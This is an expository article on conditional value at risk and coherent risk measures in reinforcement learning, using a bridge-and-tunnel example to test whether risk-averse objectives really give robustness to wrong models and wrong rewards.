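# Risk-averse objectives and robustness to wrong models and wrong rewards

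## Risk measures, worst-case expectations and robustness certificates

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, so that a decision-maker can rank gambles. The simplest risk measure is the average. People who run banks or design flood defences usually want a measure that gives bad results more weight, and a popular choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst cases. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by pursuing a numerical reward, have adopted CVaR as an objective for their agents. An agent that optimises CVaR is risk-averse, meaning that it accepts a worse average in exchange for milder bad cases.

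A risk-averse agent plans with a model of the world that may be wrong. By a known theorem, CVaR and a family of related risk measures each equal the worst average cost over a certain set of alternative models. People often take this as protection against a wrong model. How much protection it gives depends on which alternatives the set contains and on what the theorem holds fixed while they vary.

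### The agent and its model

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the standard model of sequential decision-making. At each step, the agent observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return is random even if the agent knows every probability exactly, because each next state is drawn at random.

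Some authors have the agent maximise a return, and others have it minimise a total cost, which is the return with its sign reversed. The bad tail of the distribution is the upper one for costs and the lower one for returns. In the formulas below, Z is the total cost of a policy.

The agent needs probabilities to compute anything about Z. The probabilities it plans with make up its *nominal model*, P, and E_P[Z] is the average cost under that model. The distribution that governs outcomes is the *true model*, Q*, which the agent never sees directly. *Misspecification* is a difference between P and Q*, or between the reward function the agent receives and the one its designers intended. These two errors affect different parts of the problem. In the lecture slides *Safe RL*, Petrik (2023) separates them in the notation, using one set of alternatives around the nominal transition probabilities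 and another around the nominal rewards.

Errors in P matter more because optimisation tends to exploit them. A planner that compares many options picks the one with the lowest modelled cost, which may be low because the option is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the names that different disciplines use for this effect, including "the optimizer's curse" and overfitting. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a decision tuned to one dataset often performs disappointingly on a second, even when both come from the same distribution.

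### A bridge, a tunnel and four ways to compare them

Suppose an agent has to cross a river by bridge or tunnel. In the agent's model, the bridge costs 10 with probability 0.98 and 100 with probability 0.02, when a blockage forces a long detour, while the tunnel always costs 20. The bridge's mean cost is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 11.8, so a risk-neutral agent, which minimises the mean cost, takes the bridge.

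An agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome compares 100 with 20 and takes the tunnel. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, criticizes both rules. He calls the mean "feeble" as a measure of risk because good outcomes can cancel bad ones, and the maximum "severely conservative" because even the most far-fetched outcome can determine the choice.

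Value at risk, an older compromise, is the smallest cost level that the outcome exceeds with probability at most α. For the bridge at α = 0.1, it is 10, because blockages happen less than one time in ten. It would still be 10 if a blockage cost a million. Petrik's first objection to the measure is that it ignores the costs inside the tail.

CVaR looks inside the tail. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases, computed under P, and α is the *risk level*: the smaller it is, the more risk-averse the agent. For the bridge at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of cases holds all of the blockages, which have probability 0.02, and then 0.08 worth of ordinary crossings to make up the number. The average over that tenth is

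(0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 10) / 0.1 = 28.

The tunnel's CVaR is 20, as a certain cost has no tail. So the CVaR agent takes the tunnel.

| Measure | Bridge | Tunnel | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.8 | 20 | Bridge |
| Value at risk, α = 0.1 | 10 | 20 | Bridge |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 28 | 20 | Tunnel |
| Maximum | 100 | 20 | Tunnel |

Rockafellar's definition of CVaR splits the probability at the boundary of the tail and includes just enough of it to make the tail the required size. This is why the worst tenth of bridge crossings includes some ordinary ones. Many texts instead describe CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at least its value at risk. Every bridge crossing costs at least 10, the value at risk, so that description gives the plain mean of 11.8. Averaging only the costs above 10 gives 100, which is also not the CVaR. Petrik's slides caution about this error for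 any cost with discrete outcomes.

A second definition avoids the trouble. In the form that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use, it is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E_P[(Z − w)⁺] / α },

where (Z − w)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds w, or zero if it does not. One can think of w as a budget that the agent sets aside in advance, with every unit of overspend charged at the rate 1/α. Raising the budget by one unit costs one unit for sure and saves 1/α whenever the cost would have run past it. The increase therefore pays for itself as long as the probability of an overrun is above α, and the best w is the value at risk. At that w the formula returns the average over the worst fraction α. For the bridge the best budget is 10, and the formula gives 10 + (0.02 × 90) / 0.1 = 28. A budget of zero would give 118, and a budget of 100 would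 give 100.

At α = 1, the worst fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR is the mean. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR rises to the maximum. Authors differ in how they define α. Rockafellar, like many in finance, uses it for the confidence level and would write 0.9 where the bridge example has 0.1. CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk.

### Coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a family that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, marked out with four properties. They called any measure with all four *coherent*. For a measure ρ applied to costs, the properties come to this:

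- Monotonicity: if Z costs no more than Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation: a fixed extra charge c raises the risk by exactly c, so ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for any λ ≥ 0. A switch from pounds to pence leaves every ranking alone.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Holding two risks together is no worse than holding them apart.

The mean, the maximum and CVaR satisfy all four properties, but some very common rules do not. Value at risk fails subadditivity. Suppose a journey crosses two bridges like the one above, and their blockages are independent. At α = 0.03, each bridge alone has a value at risk of 10. But the chance that at least one is blocked is about 0.04, which exceeds α, so the value at risk of the whole journey is 110 rather than 20. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation fails monotonicity. Suppose a gamble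 costs 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. It never costs more than a certain cost of 100. Yet its mean is 90 and its standard deviation is 30, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 150, compared with 100 for the certain cost.

Positive homogeneity is the most criticized property. Rockafellar reports doubts about it "on various fronts" and defines a wider class of measures that need not satisfy it. The entropic risk measure, which penalizes bad outcomes exponentially, is not coherent because ρ(2Z) is greater than 2ρ(Z) for any uncertain cost Z. This violates positive homogeneity and, when Z′ = Z, subadditivity.

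### The worst-case form

What makes coherence matter here is a representation theorem. If ρ is coherent, then there is a set U of probability distributions such that, for every cost Z,

ρ(Z) = max over Q in U of E_Q[Z].

A set over which someone takes a worst case like this is called an *ambiguity set*. Writers on risk measures call it a "risk envelope", and writers on robust planning often call it an "uncertainty set". Kuhn and colleagues credit the theorem to Artzner and his co-authors and to later work by Delbaen, who needed a technical continuity condition for infinitely many possible outcomes. The finite version is older than the idea of coherence. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) traces it to Peter Huber's 1981 work in statistics.

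It is easy to prove that if ρ is the highest average cost over a set of distributions, then it has the four properties. Subadditivity holds because a single distribution has to be the worst case for Z + Z′, whereas Z and Z′ taken separately may each have a different worst case. The other three properties are even easier to prove. The converse, that any ρ with the four properties can be written this way for some set of distributions, is harder to prove and relies on convex duality.

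For CVaR the set has a simple description in terms of the *density ratio*, which is how many times likelier an outcome is under another distribution Q than under the nominal model P. The ambiguity set of CVaR holds every distribution whose density ratio is at most 1/α at every outcome:

CVaR_α(Z) = max { E_Q[Z] : Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω }.

To see why, suppose an opponent can redistribute the agent's probabilities to make the average cost as high as possible, subject only to the cap and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. The opponent assigns the highest-cost outcome 1/α times its nominal probability, then does the same for the next highest, and continues until the assigned probabilities sum to 1. This happens when those outcomes have a combined nominal probability of α, because α × 1/α = 1. All lower-cost outcomes get probability zero. The resulting average cost is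 the average over the worst fraction α under P, which is CVaR. The opponent cannot do better, because any probability taken from one of the chosen outcomes could only go to a lower-cost one.

With α = 0.1, the cap lets the opponent multiply the bridge's blocking probability by ten, from 0.02 to 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the open bridge. The mean is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, the same as before. A CVaR agent whose model gives a 2% chance of a blockage thus rates the bridge exactly as a risk-neutral agent would if its model gave a 20% chance. The tunnel has only one outcome in the model, so redistributing probability cannot change its cost of 20.

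*Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) calls CVaR a "robustified" expectation because of this identity, and Chow and colleagues extend the identity from single outcomes to whole trajectories. Other coherent measures have differently shaped ambiguity sets. Entropic value at risk, for example, takes the worst case over all distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of P. Because that divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, bounding it limits the overall departure from P, whereas CVaR limits the departure at each outcome.

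### What a robustness certificate is

Ambiguity sets are also used outside the theory of risk measures. In distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn and colleagues survey, a modeller who does not know the true distribution chooses a set of candidates and looks for the decision with the best worst case over that set. The approach goes back to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many papers a newsvendor should stock when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. In more recent work, the set often contains all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, typically the empirical distribution of past data.

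The formula is the one in the representation theorem, but the modeller arrives at the set by a different route. A risk measure comes with its ambiguity set attached. In distributionally robust optimization the set is the modeller's responsibility, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say what it is supposed to achieve: it should contain the true distribution with high confidence, and still be small enough to leave out pathological cases that would make the decision needlessly timid. When the set U does contain Q*, a guarantee follows in one line:

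E_Q*[Z] ≤ max over Q in U of E_Q[Z].

Nobody can compute the left-hand side, because nobody knows Q*. The right-hand side is computable, at least in principle, and it bounds the left.

A *robustness certificate* combines a performance bound that holds for every model in a stated set with evidence that the true model is in the set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use "certificate" only for the bound, and call the probability that the true expected cost stays below it "reliability". Their evidence is statistical and relies on independent samples from the true distribution. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) proves a bound on the expected cost of the chosen decision that holds with a stated confidence. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also proves such a bound, and limits how far it can exceed the lowest cost that any decision could achieve.

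The CVaR of the bridge supplies the first part of a certificate. If the costs of 10 and 100 are right, the mean cost is at most 28 for every blocking probability up to 0.2. The second part requires evidence from outside the calculation, such as the highway authority's closure records, that the real blocking probability is no higher than 0.2. If the real probability is 0.3, the theorem still holds, but the bound of 28 does not apply and the mean cost of the bridge is 37.

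Good test results do not amount to a certificate. Suppose engineers run the agent on ten simulated rivers with altered traffic and its costs stay low on all ten. They have learned its costs on those rivers and may reasonably expect it to do well on an eleventh that resembles them, but they have no bound for the eleventh and no stated set to which it would have to belong. Tests can become part of a certificate if the test conditions are a fair sample of the conditions the agent will meet in use, as the samples are in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's argument. A certificate does not imply good performance. With the same two costs, a bound of 100 on the bridge holds for any blocking probability but does not help in choosing a route.

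## The argument from risk aversion to robustness

A CVaR agent takes the tunnel, and in doing so it minimises the worst average cost over a set of alternative models. It is a short step from there to a broader claim, that the agent's policy will hold up even if its model or its reward function is wrong. Written out in full, the inference runs like this:

1. The CVaR of a policy's cost equals its worst-case expected cost over an ambiguity set U.
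2. A policy that minimises CVaR therefore has the best worst case over U that any policy can achieve.
3. The true model Q* lies in U.
4. The reward function that the agent received is the one its designers intended.

Conclusion: the policy is robust to errors in the model and in the reward.

Premise (1) is the representation theorem applied to CVaR. Premise (2) follows because the theorem makes each policy's CVaR equal to its worst-case expected cost, so a policy that minimises one also minimises the other. A small complication is that U is a set of distributions over trajectories, and the policy influences which trajectories occur. If policies are deterministic, a single set of transition models still works for all of them. If they are randomised, as Grand-Clément points out, the set depends on the policy, and the imagined opponent can change the agent's action probabilities as well as the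 transition probabilities.

Premises (3) and (4) are claims about the world and about what the designers wanted, so no calculation with P can establish them. Authors who make the inference usually leave both unstated. The conclusion is that the agent is protected against a wrong reward, yet premise (4) assumes that the reward is right. Without premise (4), the argument still bounds the cost in the agent's specification, but the designers may care about a different cost.

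### Osogami's equivalence

*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) connected two lines of research that had developed independently. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner does not know the transition probabilities exactly and minimises the expected cost under the worst ones in an uncertainty set. In a risk-sensitive Markov decision process, the planner treats the probabilities as "exactly known" and minimises a risk measure of the cost.

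Osogami's risk measure is an iterated form of CVaR. The planner works backwards from the last step. At each state it adds the immediate cost to the CVaR of the next state's value, where an ordinary planner would use the mean. Each CVaR is the worst-case mean when next-state probabilities can be up to 1/α times their nominal values. The backward calculation is therefore the same as for a robust problem in which any transition can become up to 1/α times as likely. Osogami proves that the two problems have the same optimal action in every state. He extends the result to weighted averages of CVaRs at different risk levels, and to random immediate costs, whose probabilities may shift by the same factor while the possible amounts stay fixed. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) derives further cases in which a robust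 problem coincides with minimising a coherent risk measure, for more general state spaces and unbounded costs.

A companion result covers the entropic risk measure:

(1/γ) ln E_P[exp(γZ)] = max over Q of { E_Q[Z] − KL(Q, P)/γ }.

Here γ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The opponent may pick any distribution that gives no weight to outcomes P rules out, but pays a penalty that grows with its distance from P. (Osogami prints the factor on the penalty as γ. It should be 1/γ, as in Grand-Clément's version.)

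Osogami wanted these equivalences for two practical reasons. Robust policies are often hard to compute, whereas dynamic programming finds risk-sensitive ones efficiently, and the robust problem gives an intuitive meaning to risk measures that are otherwise hard to interpret. Neither use requires premise (3). By stipulation, the true transition probabilities lie in the uncertainty set in the robust problem and equal the nominal ones in the risk-sensitive problem. The theorem shows that a policy optimal for one problem is optimal for the other, but it doesn't establish which stipulation is true of a particular river or robot.

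### Proposition 1 of Chow and colleagues

Chow and colleagues apply CVaR once, to the total cost of a trajectory, as in the bridge example. Under the nominal model, a trajectory x₁, …, x_T from a fixed starting state x₀ has probability

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P₁(x₁|x₀) × P₂(x₂|x₁) × … × P_T(x_T|x_{T−1}).

An adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor δ_t(x_t|x_{t−1}), which may be above or below 1, provided that the probabilities out of each state still sum to 1. The adversary also has a budget η ≥ 1, and the product of the factors along any trajectory must not exceed it:

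δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η.

Doubling the probability of three transitions in a row, for example, takes a budget of 8. Chow and colleagues gloss the constraint as meaning that "the worst cannot happen at each time". Proposition 1 is then

CVaR_{1/η}(Z) = sup E_P̂[Z],

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all perturbed models P̂ within the budget.

The proof begins with the expected cost under a perturbed model. This is a sum over trajectories, and each term is the trajectory's cost times a product of nominal probabilities and factors. Collecting the nominal probabilities in one place and the factors in another gives

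E_P̂[Z] = Σ P(x₁, …, x_T) × δ(x₁, …, x_T) × Z(x₁, …, x_T),

where δ without a subscript is the product of the factors along the trajectory. So δ is the density ratio of the perturbed model to the nominal one. It is never negative. Its average under P is 1, because the perturbed probabilities sum to 1. And by the budget constraint it never exceeds η. These are exactly the conditions for membership of CVaR's ambiguity set at risk level α = 1/η. The last step lets δ range over every function with these three properties, and the representation theorem identifies the highest attainable average as CVaR_{1/η}(Z).

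That last step needs correcting because it assumes that any such δ splits into factors of the permitted form. Grand-Clément splits δ by dividing the perturbed probability of each next state, given the history so far, by its nominal probability. The resulting factors generally depend on the whole history, whereas Chow and colleagues write factors that depend only on the previous state.

A small example shows the difference. An agent makes two crossings, each of which costs 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the state between them does not record what the first one cost. At α = 3/4, the CVaR of the total cost is (0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.75 = 4/3. To raise the expected cost to 4/3, the adversary must rule out a total cost of 0, so it has to make the second crossing cost 1 whenever the first cost 0. An adversary with no memory of the first crossing can reach at most 7/6. The identity in Proposition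 1 therefore requires history-dependent perturbations. The robustness interpretation still holds for memoryless perturbations because they are a subset of the history-dependent ones, so CVaR is still an upper bound on the expected cost under any of them.

The proposition concerns the cost of a fixed policy. Minimising both sides over policies turns it into premise (2).

### How authors state the claim

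Before setting up their proposition, Chow and colleagues conclude that "by minimizing CVaR, the decision maker also guarantees robustness of the policy". The preceding sentence restricts the perturbations to a budget, and their abstract describes CVaR as expected cost under worst-case modelling errors "for a given error budget". With that qualifier, the statement is correct and amounts to premises (1) and (2). Their concluding section omits the budget when it recommends CVaR for computing policies "robust with respect to both stochasticity and model perturbations". Their adversary changes only the transition probabilities, so the claim does not extend to a wrong cost function. They also provide a different kind of evidence, from a grid-world experiment with displaced obstacles.

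Some later authors kept a qualifier. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents that learn only from previously collected data, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) write that risk-averse criteria guarantee robustness of the average performance "with respect to particular distribution shifts". The word "particular" is necessary because the guarantee does not cover every shift.

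Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) give a plainer version of the argument in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*: "optimizing a CVaR objective introduces robustness to model misspecification". They attribute this to the worst-case form of CVaR and call the connection "well established". They add that the adversary's perturbations share a budget over the whole trajectory, but give no reason to think that a learned model's errors fit within that budget. Their algorithm trains a policy on low-return trajectories from a generative model. It did well in tests with altered physics, but this does not show that premise (3) held.

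A similar claim exists for the entropic measure. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, say that researchers favour exponential utility partly because it can be interpreted as "a robust control criterion under model uncertainty". Their own guarantee covers an attacker who shifts the agent's observations by a limited total amount while the true state stays the same. To derive it, they add random noise to the observations, which smooths the policy's behaviour, and solve a separate optimisation problem for a lower bound on the policy's performance. They do not rely on the robust-control interpretation, and they set the risk aversion used in training independently of the size of the attack. Increasing risk aversion improved the certified bound up to a point, after which the policies became too conservative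 and the bound fell.

### What does follow

The defensible part of the inference is a conditional statement. If no outcome is more than 1/α times likelier under the true model than under the nominal one, then the true expected cost is at most the nominal CVaR:

if Q*(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω, then E_Q*[Z] ≤ CVaR_α(Z).

The proof takes one line and does not need the representation theorem. For any budget w,

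E_Q*[Z] ≤ w + E_Q*[(Z − w)⁺] ≤ w + E_P[(Z − w)⁺]/α,

and choosing the w that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into CVaR_α(Z). The first inequality holds because no cost exceeds w plus its own overspend. The second uses the condition on Q*.

If the true distribution lies outside the set, the bound is no longer guaranteed, but it may still hold. Suppose the bridge toll is sometimes waived, so that a crossing costs 5. The agent's model gives a waiver probability 0.01, a blockage 0.02 and an ordinary crossing 0.97, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 28. If the toll is in fact waived half the time and the model is right about blockages, the density ratio for a waiver is 50, far above the cap of 10. But the true mean cost is 9.3, well below 28, because the model's large error was to underestimate how often crossings are cheaper.

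U contains exactly the models for which the bound holds for every cost function. If Q* is outside U, some outcome has a true probability greater than 1/α times its nominal probability. When the cost is 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others, the true expected cost is the outcome's true probability, which exceeds the CVaR. For a particular policy and cost, the bound also holds for some models outside U, but identifying them requires knowing something about Q*.

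Even when the true model lies in U, the CVaR policy can have a higher mean cost than the risk-neutral policy. In the original two-outcome example, the bridge's mean cost is 10 + 90p when the blocking probability is p, which is below the tunnel's 20 if p is less than 1/9. If the true probability is 0.05, the true model is in U and the tunnel's bound of 20 is correct, but the risk-neutral agent on the bridge has a mean cost of 14.5. The CVaR agent accepts an extra mean cost of 5.5 for protection against a higher blocking probability, which it turned out not to need. That may be sensible, but "robust" can suggest better performance under the true model, which the theorem does not guarantee.

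The bound also covers only the average true cost, not its tail. Someone who adopts CVaR to avoid bad outcomes presumably wants the worst tenth of real crossings to be tolerable, and the nominal CVaR does not bound their cost. Ni and Lai (2024) address this problem in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, saying that Chow and colleagues only "roughly mention" robustness. They introduce a separate model-error budget K and minimise the highest CVaR over all models within it. If K caps the density ratio over whole trajectories, the two allowances, K and 1/α, multiply to K/α. The worst CVaR at level α then equals the nominal CVaR at level α/K, so protecting against both bad outcomes and model error requires a lower level than protecting against either alone. (Ni and Lai set K for each transition, where the factors would compound over several steps.) For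 the original bridge with α = 0.1 and K = 2, the result is CVaR at 0.05, or 46. Doubling the blocking probability to 0.04 and computing the CVaR at 0.1 gives the same figure.

### Supplying the missing premise

Some recent work starts from the set of models and derives the risk-sensitive objective from it. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), the designer first chooses a limit ε on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true dynamics and the nominal ones. Duality then converts the worst case over that set into an exponentially weighted average under the nominal model, minus an offset of ε/η, where η is the degree of risk aversion. With η fixed, the offset is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. But without the offset, the computed return is not a guaranteed lower bound over the set. A designer who chooses η by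 preference and omits the offset has an ordinary risk-averse objective with no stated ε. The choice of ε still needs evidence, but starting from the set of models at least makes that choice explicit.

Others keep CVaR and add a second set of distributions around it. *DR2-MPPI* (2026) describes a controller for robots among moving obstacles. It takes the worst CVaR over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the predicted obstacle motion. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In practice the robot keeps a wider clearance, and experiments showed better separation when predictions were off. The paper cautions that "these results do not constitute a safety guarantee", because the radius of the set was chosen empirically. Insurers have a similar difficulty, since data on extreme losses are sparse and competing catastrophe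 models can disagree widely about them. In *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026), a planner chooses the single allocation of losses that minimises the largest risk assessment across a list of candidate models. Neither method would need the addition if a risk measure's built-in set reliably covered the plausible errors.

Making the nominal model more accurate helps, but CVaR is more sensitive to its errors than the mean is. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the agent's losses while it learns, with one term for errors in the reward and another for errors in the transition model. The transition term carries a factor of 1/α, and the bridge example shows why. If the true blocking probability is 0.03 instead of 0.02, the mean cost rises from 11.8 to 12.7, while the CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from 28 to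 37, an increase ten times as large.

Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that mixing a tiny probability of an extreme cost into P can move CVaR by any amount, as it can the mean, but hardly moves value at risk. CVaR is therefore not robust in the statistical sense, which requires that slightly contaminating the data changes a quantity only slightly. Shapiro and Li note that some authors count this in CVaR's favour, because a measure of risk ought to respond to possible large losses. Even so, it counts against premise (3). If the bridge has one chance in a thousand of a collapse that costs a million, and the rest of the model stays in proportion, the CVaR at α = 0.1 jumps from 28 to about 10,028. An agent whose model omits the collapse still computes 28, far below the true mean cost of about 1,012. The true distribution is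 outside U even though the agent's model is wrong about the probability of any event by at most 0.001.

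## The ambiguity set is built around the agent's own model

The bridge's CVaR is 28 when the model omits a collapse that costs a million, and about 10,028 when the model includes it. This is because every member of the ambiguity set is the nominal model with its probabilities multiplied by weights between 0 and 1/α, so an outcome with nominal probability 0 has probability 0 in every member.

Lowering α does not add weight to outcomes that have zero probability in the model. At α = 0.001 an outcome's probability can be multiplied by up to 1,000, but a probability of 0 stays 0. As α goes to 0, CVaR tends to the maximum cost among outcomes that have positive probability in the model. The same limit applies at each step, since the adversary in Chow and colleagues' proposition multiplies the model's own transition probabilities. If the model rules out a transition, no budget η can make it possible.

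Other coherent measures also ignore outcomes that have probability zero under P. Shapiro and Li state the monotonicity axiom relative to P, so that if a cost Z is at least as large as Z′, except perhaps on outcomes of nominal probability zero, then Z is at least as risky. Two costs that differ only on such outcomes therefore have equal risk, because the axiom applies in both directions. Some ambiguity sets, such as Wasserstein balls, do allow outcomes that P rules out, but a modeller has to choose such a set separately because using CVaR doesn't provide one.

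### The flooded tunnel

In the agent's model the tunnel always costs 20. Suppose that in truth it floods with probability 0.3 and that a flooded crossing costs 1,000. The true expected cost is then

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 314.

The model has only one outcome for the tunnel, so the tunnel's CVaR is 20 at every risk level. The bridge's CVaR is 10 + 1.8/α when α is at least 0.02, and 100 when α is smaller. When α is below 0.18, the bridge's CVaR is above 20, so the agent takes the tunnel.

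| Risk level α | CVaR of bridge | CVaR of tunnel | Route taken | True mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 11.8 | 20 | Bridge | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 20 | Bridge | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 20 | Tunnel | 314 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 20 | Tunnel | 314 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 20 | Tunnel | 314 |

The last column assumes the model is right about the bridge. The risk-neutral agent's average loss is 11.8, and the risk-averse agent's is more than 26 times as large. Making the risk-averse agent more cautious only strengthens its preference for the tunnel.

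The risk-neutral agent knows no more about floods than the CVaR agent. It takes the bridge because the bridge has the lower modelled mean, and if the missing danger had been a bridge collapse, the CVaR agent would have been the lucky one. The example shows that premise (3), that the true model lies in the ambiguity set, can fail at every α at once, and that the risk-averse policy can then do much worse than the risk-neutral one. It does not show that risk aversion generally does worse under a wrong model.

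CVaR reacts strongly to a small modelled probability of disaster, but only if the model includes the disaster. A model that understates a danger can have the same effect as one that omits it. If the agent's model gives the flood a probability of 0.0005, the tunnel's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20 + (0.0005 × 980)/0.1 = 24.9, which is below the bridge's 28, so the agent still takes the tunnel. At a modelled probability of 0.001, the tunnel's CVaR rises to 29.8 and the agent switches to the bridge. That is the right choice, even though 29.8 is not a bound on the tunnel's true mean cost of 314, because the true flood probability is 300 times the modelled one, far beyond the cap of 10.

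### Choosing by a modelled tail

A planner that minimises modelled cost tends to pick options whose cost the model underestimates. When it minimises modelled tail risk, it tends to pick actions whose dangers the model omits or understates. Among equally dangerous actions, it picks the one with the lowest modelled risk.

This is a form of the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. According to the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, if the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options, and about two with thirty. Good statistical practice does not remove the effect.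 *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that large spurious benefits can appear even when the model is accurate and well specified, the historical data come from random assignment, and the analyst evaluates the policy on a separate part of the data.

Omitted dangers are a harder case than the one Smith and Winkler analyse, because they bias the estimates from the start. Leaving a possible flood out of the model can only make a tunnel look better. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that treats each estimate as noisy evidence and discounts it accordingly, which amounts to including uncertainty about the model in P. This helps with an omitted flood only if the prior allows that the model may be missing something.

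The curse affects risk-neutral agents too, but it is worse under CVaR because a tail average rests on few observations. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, measured the effect in simulated markets where they knew the true distribution. A simulated investor saw a limited history of returns on five assets and chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR. With normally distributed returns, the estimates were only slightly too low for randomly drawn portfolios but much further below the true values for the optimised ones. The data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the selection.

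The results were worse in a market where, with probability 0.05 each month, a shock with a heavier tail hit all five assets together. The investor saw 50 months of data, knew the true mean returns, and aimed for an expected return of 40 basis points (0.4%) a month while minimising the average loss in the worst 1% of months (the CVaR). One per cent of 50 months is half a month, so the estimated CVaR of a portfolio was its loss in the worst month on record, and any larger loss had probability zero in the investor's model. Over 50 repetitions, the CVaR that the investor computed ranged from 1,053 to 4,957 basis points, while the true CVaR of the same portfolios ranged from 2,736 to 10,610. Portfolios that minimised variance for the same expected return had a true CVaR between 2,721 and 2,992, so even an investor who cared only about CVaR would have done better in this market to minimise variance.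 With 400 months of data, the true CVaR of the CVaR-minimising portfolios fell to between 2,728 and 3,388, but few investors would trust 33 years of returns to describe next month.

Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, describes an extreme version that affects every coherent measure. Suppose asset A happened to return at least d more than asset B in every month of the sample. An investor who buys λ units of A and shorts λ units of B then gains at least λd in every outcome in the data. By monotonicity and the translation property, the portfolio's measured risk falls by at least λd. Nothing limits λ, so the optimal position is infinite. Kondor calls this a "false arbitrage alert", because A may not dominate B on a longer record. Such samples are rare with few assets and a long history, but their probability is never zero. He still thinks regulators were right to prefer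 expected shortfall to value at risk, and recommends regularisation, a family of statistical methods that prevent extreme solutions when data are scarce.

The selection effect does little damage if the errors are small for every option. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives an elementary bound. Let J be the true score of an option and Ĵ the modelled one, with lower scores better, and suppose that they differ by at most ε for every option. If x̂ minimises Ĵ and x* minimises J, then

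J(x̂) ≤ Ĵ(x̂) + ε ≤ Ĵ(x*) + ε ≤ J(x*) + 2ε.

The chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the search for x̂ stops within δ of the minimum, the bound becomes 2ε + δ. The bound requires the error to be at most ε for every option, which is hard to establish. A low average error in validation is not enough, because the optimiser may choose the option where the error is largest. In the river example, with modelled CVaR as Ĵ and true mean cost as J, the error is 16.2 for the bridge and 294 for the tunnel.

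Large errors don't affect the choice if they are the same for every option. If the model omits a ferry strike that adds 50 to either crossing, both scores are 50 too low and the better route still comes first. Statistically independent errors can still be harmful, since they produce the disappointments of 0.85 and two standard deviations. The expected disappointment shrinks as the gap between the options' true values grows, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their original simulations.

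### A separate set for each policy

So far P has stood for a single distribution, but a planning agent has a transition model, and each policy π turns that model into a different distribution P^π over trajectories. The CVaR of π is a worst case over a set built from that distribution:

U(π) = { Q : Q(x) ≤ P^π(x)/α for every trajectory x }.

At α = 0.1, the bridge's set contains every blocking probability from 0 to 0.2, while the tunnel's set contains only the nominal distribution. The agent is therefore comparing 28, the bridge's figure under the worst of a wide range of models, with 20, the tunnel's figure under its only model.

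The imagined opponent therefore has the most freedom where the model already predicts variation, and none where it predicts a single result. The model may predict a single result because the process really is that regular, or because whoever built the model never recorded the thing that varies. P^π, and therefore the CVaR, is the same in both cases.

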